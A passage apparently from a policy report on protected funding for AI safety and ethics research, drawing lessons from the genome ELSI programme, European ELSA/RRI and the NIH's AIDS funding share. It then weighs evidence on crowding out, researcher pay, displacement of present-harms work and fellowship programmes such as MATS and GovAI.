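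The evidence is stronger that ELSI had little power to steer the science. Congress reserved money to study ethical issues but did not require anyone to respond to the findings. In 1992 a House committee recommended a separate advisory commission, paid for partly with ELSI money. Michael Yesley later argued that a committee would have influenced policy much more than academic research did. Zwart and colleagues rightly object that governments can't make good policy without good research, but the research still needs to reach someone with authority to use it.

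Dolan and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They think bodies outside the NIH should make national science policy, and that funders should say clearly who will turn research into usable advice. They would not require every ELSI programme to prove a direct effect on policy. A philosopher can write a valuable analysis of genetic privacy without knowing how to draft a bill, so the funder could pay someone else to draft it.

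### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The ELSI programme survived proposed cuts to the NIH. The Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by 41% and reducing its 27 institutes to eight, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped under Trump* (2026). Congress refused to do either. If Congress had cut NHGRI's grants by 41%, the 5% minimum for ELSI would have fallen from its 2023 level of $23.5 million to about $14 million, with no change in the ELSI law.

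By spring 2025, NHGRI's director had left and his temporary replacement was on administrative leave, according to GenomeWeb's *Concerns Rise Over Potential End of Public Health Genomics in US*. The NIH as a whole also committed its money more slowly, running about 44 days behind its 2021–2024 average pace in the 2025 financial year and 42 days behind in early July 2026. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw NHGRI's grants until the end of 2025, told NPR that awards she had signed were stopped after an extra review. She said the objections came from the health department, the White House or its budget office.

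NPR did not report how many of the delayed grants were for ELSI research. But the 5% law does not protect against such delays, because it sets a total for the year and does not guarantee funding for any particular project. Officials could also meet the minimum while rejecting the most critical proposals.

The institute still planned to continue the programme. In May 2026 NHGRI (2026) proposed renewing its main ELSI funding calls with only minor wording changes. Large projects could last up to five years and exploratory ones up to three. The institute has also extended ELSI research to AI. In an update the same month, NHGRI (2026) described a consortium that would develop AI tools to predict how harmful genetic variants cause disease, and would study the ethical, legal and social issues these tools raise.

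Project selection may change more than the funding calls do. In August, NHGRI's acting director, Hutter (2026), told researchers in *Inside Extramural* that the institute had joined a common NIH funding strategy and that the NIH was changing how it reviews and funds applications.

### How Europe changed the label

The European Union began its own version in 1994, called ELSA (ethical, legal and social aspects). The word "aspects" replaced "implications" partly because researchers disliked the suggestion that the science comes first and its social effects follow. Several countries then reserved a share of their genetics budgets for ELSA research.

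In 2001 the Dutch government put €189 million into genomics and earmarked 4%, or about €7.6 million, for social and ethical research. The Netherlands Genomics Initiative, which ran the programme, later spent 5% of its budget on this work. Part of the money supported a Centre for Society and Genomics, which had about 50 projects and €25 million for research, communication and education. Norway gave ELSA between 2% and 5% of the funding in its biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes. Officials could cut the share by more than half and still stay within that range.

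Zwart and colleagues call 2002–2012 the golden years of ELSA. The European Commission then began to promote a different label, Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI). René von Schomberg, a Commission official who helped define the term, said RRI treated ethics "as a stimulus, not as an obstacle". In his view, ELSA had focused on preventing bad effects, whereas RRI also meant asking which good effects society wanted from a technology. Zwart and colleagues call this view of ELSA a caricature, because ELSA researchers had also tried to influence technologies at an early stage.

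The new label came with different rules about what researchers could study. As funding for the Dutch genomics centre was running out, the Dutch research council launched its own version of RRI, which emphasised partnerships with companies and the competitiveness of Dutch industry. One call listed the eligible issues and the questions applicants had to address on each. Under ELSA, a philosopher might have proposed studying how genetic testing changes people's attitudes to disability. Under a call like this, the philosopher would have had a better chance with a study of how a company could design a test that customers would accept.

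The case is limited evidence because Zwart and colleagues had worked in ELSA research, which gave them a stake in the old label, and they studied official texts rather than the resulting projects. RRI also covered public engagement, open access to research, gender equality and science education, which are not only industry concerns. But the Dutch calls show how funders can redirect a field without abolishing its budget. Britain's AI institute later narrowed its purpose in a similar way when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

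RRI had its own money only briefly. It was a theme across Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020, and the section responsible for it, Science with and for Society, had about €460 million, or 0.6% of the total. Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021, includes responsible research among its aims but has no separate section for it. The Netherlands has revived the older name on a small scale, for a group of "ELSA labs" that study AI.

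### A tenth of the budget for AIDS

The NIH's AIDS reservation was more than a hundred times larger than the ELSI set-aside. AIDS research had grown quickly during the 1980s, under heavy pressure from patients and activists, and by 1990 it received nearly 10% of the NIH budget. In the early 1990s Congress and NIH leaders came to treat 10% as the proper share, so the reservation preserved a level of funding that AIDS research had already reached.

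No statute set the 10% share for AIDS research. It rested on an understanding between the NIH and the politicians who funded the agency. The 1993 act that created the ELSI minimum did strengthen the NIH's Office of AIDS Research, which plans this work across the agency's institutes.

Because their budget was protected, AIDS researchers shared in the NIH's growth without having to compete with cancer or heart disease researchers for the money. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the agency's budget to about $27 billion, and AIDS spending rose from about $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion.

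The research produced major results. In 1994 an NIH-funded trial found that the drug AZT cut the transmission of HIV from mothers to their babies by about two thirds. In 2011 another found that early treatment made people with HIV 96% less likely to infect their partners. American deaths from HIV fell from more than 40,000 in 1995 to under 7,000 in 2015, mainly because of drug combinations that companies and publicly funded scientists had developed. The 10% rule doesn't account for all of this progress, since the 1994 trial began before the rule was well established and the NIH would have funded much AIDS research without it.

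This success also weakened the case for a protected budget. By 2015 AIDS killed far fewer Americans than heart disease or Alzheimer's disease, and some politicians and patient groups asked why AIDS research should keep a tenth of the budget. Supporters could reply that AIDS still killed about a million people a year worldwide, and that research on it had helped scientists understand the immune system and treat other viruses.

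Critics also questioned what the money was paying for. A fixed share can encourage scientists to relabel their work to qualify for it. A scientist who studies heart disease, for example, could add some patients with HIV to a trial and apply for AIDS money. In August 2015 the NIH published new priorities for AIDS funding, including a vaccine, better treatments and a cure. It gave low priority to projects with only an incidental connection to HIV.

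That December the NIH announced that it would no longer reserve 10% for AIDS. Its director, Francis Collins, had overseen the ELSI programme in the 1990s. He could end the AIDS reservation without a new law, but not the ELSI minimum, which was set by statute.

The NIH's annual spending on AIDS research still rose afterwards, from about $3 billion in 2015 to about $3.3 billion in 2023. But the agency's total budget grew much faster, so the AIDS share fell to roughly 7%. A 10% share would have provided nearly $1.5 billion more in 2023.

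### What carries over to AI

The table compares the programmes. The AIDS reservation protected research on a disease, whereas the others protected research on the effects of a science.

| Programme | Protected share | Budget it came from | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ELSI | 3%, then at least 5% | Genome institute's outside grants | Agency decision, then a 1993 statute | Still running in 2026 |
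| Department of Energy ELSI | 3% | Department's genome funding | Agency decision | Closed |
| Dutch ELSA | 4%, then 5% | National genomics programme | Government and programme decisions | Gave way to a version of RRI |
| NIH AIDS research | About 10% | Whole NIH budget | Understanding between Congress and the NIH | Ended in 2015 |

The sociologist Alondra Nelson wants AI to have an equivalent of ELSI. Her *An ELSI for AI* (2025) cites recent harms, including the wrongful arrest of a man whom facial recognition software had misidentified. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) reports that she thinks affected communities should have a central part in such a programme. Their involvement would address a weakness of ELSI, which mostly gave a voice to people who knew how to apply for a research grant.

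The biggest difference between genome research and AI research is who pays for it. The NIH and the Department of Energy controlled the US government's genome budget, so they could set aside 3% or 5% of it for ELSI. When the company Celera began its own human genome project in 1998, neither set-aside applied to it. Most advanced AI research is also outside government budgets. By Stanford University's count, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024.

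A set-aside on public AI money would therefore be small compared with the industry's spending. If UK Research and Innovation reserved 5% of its £1.6 billion AI strategy, safety and ethics researchers would get £20 million a year for four years. That would more than cover the cost of the earlier British ethics programmes, but it would not affect what any company spends. Five percent of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024 would be about $1.7 billion. To reach that money, a government would have to tax companies, require them by law to fund the research, or make such funding a condition of public contracts.

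Public AI programmes would also benefit from a statute, and legislators could easily copy the ELSI exception for years with too few good proposals. They would need to state exactly which budget the percentage applies to, because NHGRI's reading and a broader one differ by about $10 million a year.

A protected budget needs separate rules to keep the research independent. In a proposal for research on geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, Dreiman and Green want 5% of the budget to go to ELSI research that is independent of the main programme, but they leave open who would control it. This question is especially important for AI because a company that paid for the research could also control access to the models. AI safety researchers often need to examine the system itself, whereas ELSI scholars could study insurance law or interview patients without a sequencing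 machine.

Another difference is that the ELSI programme began before most genetic tests existed, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI. Zwart and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its effects are easiest to see once it is widely used. Funding for AI ethics would now come too late for the chatbots and facial recognition systems in Nelson's examples, but it could still come early for systems that companies have yet to build.

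ELSI is a better model for AI ethics and governance research than for technical safety research. An ELSI scholar can succeed by persuading a legislature to ban genetic discrimination, without changing how a sequencing machine works. Alignment research is more like AIDS research because both have to produce something that works. But doctors had good reason to prescribe a successful AIDS drug, and companies could make money by selling it, whereas an AI developer may have little reason to adopt a safety method that mainly protects outsiders.

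AIDS research also had an unusually clear measure of progress. Officials could count infections and deaths, and they eventually used the falling American toll to reconsider the 10%. Governments can also count wrongful arrests and some kinds of AI accident, but not disasters that haven't happened. A decade without a catastrophe could therefore mean that the safety research worked or that the danger was always small.

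## Does protected funding crowd out other research and other funders?

Public research money attracts private money more often than it replaces it, at least in the industries economists have studied. A shortage of qualified researchers is a more serious problem, because much of a new budget can then go to higher pay. The evidence on both points comes from defence, medicine and other fields, not from AI safety grants. The most disputed claim is that money for extreme risks displaces research on discrimination, working conditions and other present harms. Researchers have studied that claim for AI itself, but they have mostly examined opinions and publications, and there is little evidence about grants.

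### Public money and company money

Suppose a company could carry out any of three safety projects that cost 10 units each, but spends its own money only on projects with an expected return of at least 8%.

| Project | Expected return to the company | Would the company pay for it? | Research added by a grant of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | Yes | 0 |
| B | 9% | Yes | 0 |
| C | 5% | No | 10 |

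A grant for Project A saves the company 10 units, which it may spend on something other than research, whereas a grant for Project C adds a project that would not otherwise exist. Public money can also crowd in private money. If the government builds a testing laboratory that makes Project C cheaper to run, the project's expected return may rise above 8%, in which case the company will pay for it.

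David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, compared 35 years of studies using a fuller version of this model, in which funding costs more as a company uses up its profits and has to borrow or sell shares. A company that can't raise any more money may have to forgo even a good project, so a grant adds its full value to the company's R&D spending.

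The model also shows how a public programme can end up paying for the wrong projects. Officials who need a high success rate have a reason to choose Project A, because projects that look commercially attractive are often the most likely to succeed. A grant to one company can also discourage its rivals, who may expect the winner to reach the market first.

David and colleagues collected 33 sets of results. The table shows how many indicated that public research money replaced private money on balance.

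| What the study examined | US data | Other data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, or parts of companies | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 19 |
| Whole industries or countries | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
| Total | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 33 |

Nearly half of the studies of companies found that public funding replaced private research spending, compared with a seventh of the studies of industries and countries. Some of that difference may be real, because one company's publicly funded research can help the rest of its industry, and a study of the recipient alone would miss that benefit.

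But studies of whole industries can also overstate how much public money increases private research spending. A scientific breakthrough may lead the government and companies to spend more on the same subject, even if neither influences the other. Public money can also raise scientists' pay, so that companies spend more on research without hiring more scientists, and the extra spending looks like crowding in.

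David and colleagues did not treat the count of studies as conclusive, because the studies covered different periods, industries and kinds of subsidy, and because defence and aerospace contracts made up a larger part of public funding in the United States than elsewhere. A company with a defence contract may invest its own money because it hopes to sell the government an aircraft later, an incentive that a university with a grant to study deceptive AI models doesn't have.

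*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) is more recent and has a stronger design. Governments may favour industries that were about to expand anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of public money. To address this, the study used predicted changes in defence research spending. These should have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects, because defence budgets rise and fall largely for military and political reasons. The data covered industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France.

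Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research. The government funding also raised private research in the same industry in other countries.

How much money that effect brings in depends on how funding was split beforehand. If the government funds 20 units of an industry's research and companies fund 80, a 10% increase in government funding adds 2 units and brings in 4 to 4.8 from companies. If each side funds 50, the government adds 5 and companies add only 2.5 to 3. At the midpoints of the rough 2025 estimates for AI safety, an extra $15 million from governments would bring in about $30 million from companies. That figure is not reliable enough to budget on, because the effect was estimated in industries where public research often leads to public purchases.

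Medicine may be a closer comparison, because much of the public money goes to universities and other non-profit bodies. The review reports a separate study by Toole of the American pharmaceutical industry, which found that a 10% increase in accumulated public basic research raised companies' research by about 5%, but only after six to eight years. Drug companies could turn the findings into products. AI companies can do the same with research on reliability, but they have less reason to follow up a method that mainly protects outsiders. A delay of six to eight years would also be very long in AI.

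The direct evidence from AI funding consists mostly of single cases. Companies and donors added money to Britain's Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the planned cost of the NSF's safety competition. These contributions show that public and private funders will pay for the same programme, but not what the private funders would otherwise have done with the money.

The field's totals are a little more informative. Current forecasts put philanthropic giving in 2026 at roughly three times its 2025 level, and government spending probably also rose. It is therefore very unlikely that donors are withdrawing from the field in general, though they might have given even more if governments had given less. A donor who finds that a government has already paid for one safety project can also fund another instead, which leaves the first project with one funder fewer but doesn't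 reduce the field's total funding.

### When money raises pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Employers therefore compete for much the same people when a government spends more. Using American survey data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary that cites his findings, reports that mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, did not get the same increases. This contrast makes it more likely that defence spending caused the rise.

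Economists measure the response with the elasticity of supply. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in pay attracts about 0.5% more researchers. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on pay and the budget grows by 20%. If *w* is the new level of pay and *N* the new number of researchers, both relative to a starting value of 1, then

*w* × *N* = 1.20, and *N* = *w*^0.5

so *w* = 1.20^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.13 and *N* ≈ 1.06. The funder gets 6% more researchers, and everyone in the field earns 13% more. About two thirds of the new money has gone on higher pay. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

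| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.9% |

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of public research spending may be 30–50% too high. A programme estimated to add 100 units of research may therefore add only about 67 to 77.

The pay rises also affect employers who receive no public money. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that has to pay its electrical engineers more because the government is hiring them too. Similarly, a university group that studies discrimination might have to match a safety institute's salary offer to keep its statistician. If its grant stays the same, it will have less money for everything else. Safety funding can therefore reduce ethics research even if no funder cuts an ethics grant.

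AI safety spending is small compared with what companies pay for AI researchers in general, whereas American defence spending was large compared with the number of physicists and aeronautical engineers. A new safety fund therefore probably won't raise pay across machine learning, but it could raise pay for the much smaller group of people who can lead an alignment laboratory.

In AI, safety institutes and universities are more often in the position of Goolsbee's computer manufacturer, whose costs rise when others spend more. For example, the US government has had difficulty hiring people to test advanced models.

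The supply of safety researchers is not fixed over several years. The number of full-time staff rose by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Pay can't explain all of that growth, because public interest in AI also rose sharply. Still, the figures suggest that a young field that can recruit from a large neighbouring one has a more flexible supply of researchers than Goolsbee's argument implies.

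Where the recruits come from also matters. If a safety fund hires someone away from capability research, its supporters may count the loss to capability research as a second benefit. But when the fund hires someone who was studying discrimination, safety research gains a researcher and another area of AI research loses one.

A fund can avoid some of the pressure on pay by buying computing power. If a fund with a budget of 100 spends 60 on pay and 40 on computing, putting another 20 into computing would give each researcher 50% more computing power without any change in salaries. But this helps only researchers whose work needs more computing, and would do little for a lawyer or a philosopher.

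Training more scientists is the longer-term remedy. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, distinguishes between subsidising the demand for scientists and subsidising their supply. A larger research budget raises demand at once, but new students take years to qualify.

### The cost of changing topics

A safety fund can also persuade established scientists to change what they study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how willing they are to do this using targeted calls from the NIH. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. AISI and the NSF have run calls in a similar form for AI safety.

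Scientists responded to the money, but how closely a funding call matched their previous work mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected a scientist's decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

In an online appendix, Myers illustrates how much funding it takes to get a scientist to change topics, using the example of one who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, would be a somewhat larger but still ordinary change. He estimates that a scientist would want about four times as much expected funding to make a change of that size.

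*Scientist led or mission oriented?* (Myers, 2019) also estimates that scientists would expect a grant of about $4 million to change their work by 30%, as scientists in the data often did. That is much more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Not all of the $4 million would be a cost of switching, because the grant would also pay for the new research.

Myers then checked whether the calls changed what the winners did. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. This is good evidence that the money paid for research that would not otherwise have happened, and that the winners were not just relabelling old projects. But both effects faded after four or five years.

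This suggests that a single round of AI safety grants can change what people study for a while but may not keep them in the field. A machine learning professor who wins a three-year alignment grant may return to other work if no second round opens.

Paying scientists to change subject may still be worthwhile. Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, and their productivity may more than offset the extra cost.

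Moving into AI safety may also be cheaper than changing direction in medicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A researcher who moves from improving a language model's accuracy to testing whether it deceives people can use the same chips and much of the same code. But a specialist in labour law who wants to research how inspectors could verify the use of AI chips would need years of study, whatever equipment was available.

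The cost of drawing scientists into a neglected subject also depends on why it is neglected. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", where the agency had no active grants. Moving scientists into a subject will cost more than usual if they find it unattractive or risky for their careers, but a modest grant may be enough if they avoid it only because nobody has offered to pay. Britain's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, so lack of money was clearly an obstacle for many people, though we can't tell from that how far any of them had to move from their existing work.

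### Extreme risks and present harms

The argument over topics intensified in 2023, when governments and AI companies began to discuss the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. That July, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had also just put £100 million into its AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the main technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit present and future dangers.

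Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* explains that a sociotechnical approach studies an AI system as part of the social systems in which people use it. For example, a technical team might test how accurately a hospital's AI system identifies urgent cases. A sociotechnical team would also ask whether nurses can overrule it, and whether patients who speak little English get worse care. If a fund paid only for the accuracy test, researchers would miss some of the ways the system could hurt people.

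Other critics objected to the culture of the field. *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with them, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also describes a *Washington Post* article about the influence of these ideas at Stanford and other elite universities. Critics in that article said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research" and that supporters were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe.

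If donors, researchers and students belong to the same small community, they may well favour questions that the community already finds important. The field's dependence on one large donor adds to this concern. But a donor's strong interest in extreme risks doesn't show that its money would otherwise have gone to ethics research, such as work on biased algorithms. The donor might have spent it on malaria or biosecurity instead.

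Lazar and Nelson's example has a similar weakness. A company that expands its alignment team while cutting its trust and safety team has changed its priorities, but it may have made the cuts to save money rather than to pay for alignment. We would need to see the company's internal budgets to know.

Some critics distrust the word "safety" even when politicians define it broadly. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". The wording of a funding call affects who applies. A researcher who studies the working conditions of people who label training data might ignore a call for "AI safety" proposals, even if its rules would allow the project.

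People who want to reserve "safety" for extreme risks have the opposite fear. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, who called mixing the two subjects "totally absurd". He thought it benefited diversity campaigners, who he said were good at navigating bureaucracies. Critics on both sides therefore treat the definition of safety as a way to decide who gets funding.

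### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extreme risks makes people care less about present ones. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

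The participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about extreme risks changed people's views of present harms, compared with the control group.

| View of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
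| AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| They are likely | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The headlines increased participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. So participants had taken in the message, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than extreme ones.

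This is good evidence against the idea that a few headlines distract the public, but much weaker evidence about funding, because the experiments measured attitudes, not grants. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas money a funder spends on one is no longer available for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank items by impact, which is closer to a budget decision, but their main published results focus on the ratings. They also surveyed the general public, not the officials and foundation staff who choose projects.

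### What happened to the grants

A few grants give more direct evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year, to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. In August 2023, after human extinction from AI had become a prominent subject, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on marginalised communities, also rose, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

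These examples count against the claim that ethics funding collapsed when extreme risks gained attention, but they can't show whether it would have grown faster without that attention. The publicity about extinction may also have made foundations more interested in AI issues of every kind, and so brought in money for work on present harms.

The examples come from private foundations with their own priorities, and public institutes may behave differently. AISI's change of scope in 2025 is the clearest case of one AI topic displacing another, because money that could have paid for work on bias was then available only for other subjects. But AISI had probably spent little on bias before then.

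The effect also depends on where the protected money comes from:

| Source of the protected money | What probably gets less |
|---|---|
| A share of a national AI programme | Computing, skills or capability research |
| A share of a general research budget | Many subjects, most of them unrelated to AI |
| A share of a joint safety and ethics fund | The other subject in that fund |
| A levy on AI companies | The companies' other projects or profits |

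AISI's allocation to 2029/30 came from a plan that was mostly about building and using AI. Without the institute, the government would probably have spent more on computing or investment in companies, not on studies of discrimination. A joint fund that defines safety narrowly is therefore a greater threat to ethics researchers than a large safety budget elsewhere in government.

### How much the agendas overlap

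Displacement matters less if the same research helps with both present problems and the risk of human extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed safety research, most of it peer-reviewed, and found work on a wide range of risks from every stage of an AI system's life. They argue that this contradicts the popular association of AI safety with preventing extinction, and they prefer to treat the field as a branch of general technology safety. Funding for a field this broad would often pay for research on present problems.

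The choice of papers affects this result. Researchers concerned with extreme risks often publish in technical reports and on online forums, which a review of peer-reviewed papers largely leaves out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that future reviews should include these sources. The review also covers only what safety researchers write about and doesn't measure how much money each subject gets.

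Some researchers mainly concerned with extinction also see an overlap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that most work relevant to extreme risks is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and presents this as an opportunity for collaboration. A method for checking why a model rejected a loan application might also help researchers detect when a more advanced model is hiding its aims.

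But the overlap works less well in the other direction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* says it leaves out many social issues around AI. Research on how little companies pay the people who label their data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a loss of human control. If a funder moved all its ethics money to alignment, interpretability researchers could probably continue much of their work under a new heading, but labour researchers could not.

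Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers rarely collaborate, so a safety fund should not take many people from ethics research in the short term. But many of the authors they studied had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that they could move. Their network analysis excluded authors with a single paper, because including them would have left too few connections to analyse, so it provides little evidence about newcomers, who may be the people most likely to choose a field based on available funding.

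*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats bias, misinformation and privacy as parts of AI safety, and argues that people should judge every attempt to prevent harm from AI on its merits. A funder who followed this advice would have a single budget and a single panel to compare, for example, a project on wrongful arrests with one on deceptive models.

That would prevent either field from losing money because of a label, but the comparison would be very hard. A panel might have to weigh a few hundred wrongful arrests a year against a small and disputed reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Two sensible people could give opposite answers because they disagree about the probability or about how much weight to give future lives. A separate minimum for each field would not resolve that disagreement, but it would stop the outcome from changing every time the panel's members changed.

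### Leaving safety to the safety fund

A protected fund could also lead other public funders to spend less. Suppose a general research council spends 20 units a year on AI safety, and the government then opens a safety fund of 50 units a year. The council's reviewers may start telling safety researchers to apply to the new fund instead. If the council's spending on safety falls to 5, the total is 55 rather than 70, even though nobody decided to cut safety research.

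Protected funding could also lead other researchers to leave safety out of their own projects. An engineer applying for a grant to build a medical AI system might not propose to study its failures, assuming the safety fund will pay someone else to do it. Safety researchers would then see the system only after the engineer had made the main design decisions.

There is no good direct evidence that protected AI funding crowds out other research or funders, and the evidence from the genetics programme is only suggestive. The US genome institute gave ethics research little more than the legal minimum, and very little of that money went to work embedded in larger genetics projects. This may be because most geneticists left the subject to specialists, or because the specialists chose to propose separate projects.

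A separate fund can still be the better choice if ordinary reviewers would have rejected the work. Myers reports that Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said targeted calls could support innovative and risky projects that might do badly in normal peer review, and could open up neglected fields. For such work, the general council's 20 units would have been closer to zero, leaving it little to withdraw.

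Funders can reduce the risk of crowding out by keeping general grants open to research that also qualifies for protected funding. A scientist whose proposal is rejected in one of the NIH's targeted calls may revise it and submit it to the agency's open competition. AI funders could adopt the same rule, and require applicants for ordinary AI grants to explain how they will test for harm. A general research council could also publish how much it spends each year on AI safety and ethics outside any protected fund. If that figure fell sharply after a new fund opened, the government would have reason to suspect that some of the new money had merely replaced existing spending.

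## Can dedicated funding produce enough researchers?

With dedicated funding, funders can train many more junior researchers within a year or two, because thousands of people already apply for a few hundred places. Experienced research leaders take much longer to develop, and funders have little control over where trainees go next. The two largest fellowship programmes discussed here report that 60–80% of former fellows work in the field, but neither figure has a comparison group.

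### From student to research leader

An independent researcher can choose a worthwhile question and answer it without close supervision. Most people become independent by going through some of the following stages, though few go through all of them.

| Stage | Usual length | What money buys | What money can't buy quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | Weeks or months, part-time | Teachers and materials | Aptitude for research |
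| Mentored fellowship | About three months, sometimes with an extension | Stipends, computing power, research managers | Mentors' time |
| Doctorate | Four to six years | Stipends, fees and equipment | Supervisors who know the field |
| First post | One to three years | Salaries and computing power | A good research group to join |
| Research leadership | Open-ended | Start-up grants and staff | Experience and judgement |

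Courses are cheap because teachers can reuse the material. They help people find out whether the subject suits them, but rarely turn anyone into a researcher.

A small grant can achieve a lot if someone is ready to lead. Timaeus, a research group that former fellows helped to found, started with $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calls the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Manifund arranged the first grant and uses the story to promote its grantmaking, so this is a hand-picked success.

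### The main fellowships

MATS, a non-profit programme that began as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs fellows with researchers from companies, universities and independent groups. In summer 2026 it offered fellows 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, a research manager and $12,000 for computing. According to MATS, about three quarters of fellows continue for another 6–12 months. Ryan Kidd, who was raising money for the programme, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

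The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Fellows carry out a supervised project and attend seminars. GovAI also hosts researchers for a year and has seconded staff to DSIT and the OECD.

| | MATS | GovAI fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Recent intake | About 120 in summer 2026 | 81 in 2025 |
| Applications | About 2,200 | 18,000 |
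| Cost | $40,800 per additional fellow | Part of GovAI's total spending of $11.9 million |
| Reported outcome | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety | About 60% hold a longer-term AI governance job a year later |
| Who collected the outcome data | MATS | GovAI |
| Comparison group | None reported | None reported |

The GovAI figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), although the director's note in that report gives 74 fellows rather than 81. GovAI's success rate excludes former fellows who are in graduate school, temporary posts or other kinds of AI safety work, whereas MATS's counts anyone working on AI safety.

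### Would the fellows have joined anyway?

MATS accepted about one applicant in 18 for summer 2026, and GovAI had one place for every 222 applications. Successful applicants are able and keen, so many of them would probably have found work in the field without a fellowship. The table shows how this affects the number of researchers MATS adds to AI safety, assuming 80 of every 100 fellows end up in the field.

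| Fellows per 100 who would have joined anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $51,000 |
| 40 | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $204,000 |

Even $204,000 might be good value for a researcher who stays for ten years. The calculation also leaves out fellows who would have joined anyway but became better researchers through the programme. But the cost per added researcher could easily be several times the cost per fellow.

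The survey data can't settle whether dedicated funding can produce enough researchers. Of roughly 446 former MATS fellows, 123 answered a survey in 2025. MATS warns in its analysis that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and that their opinions of how much the programme helped are "not a controlled estimate".

MATS could get a much better answer at little cost by comparing the careers of the fellows it admitted for summer 2026 with those of the about 63 applicants it put on the waiting list. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would be better still, because those admitted and those rejected would then differ only by chance. This probably wouldn't lower standards much. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an unsigned analysis, found that information from applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding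 test strongly predicted who got in but not how well they then did.

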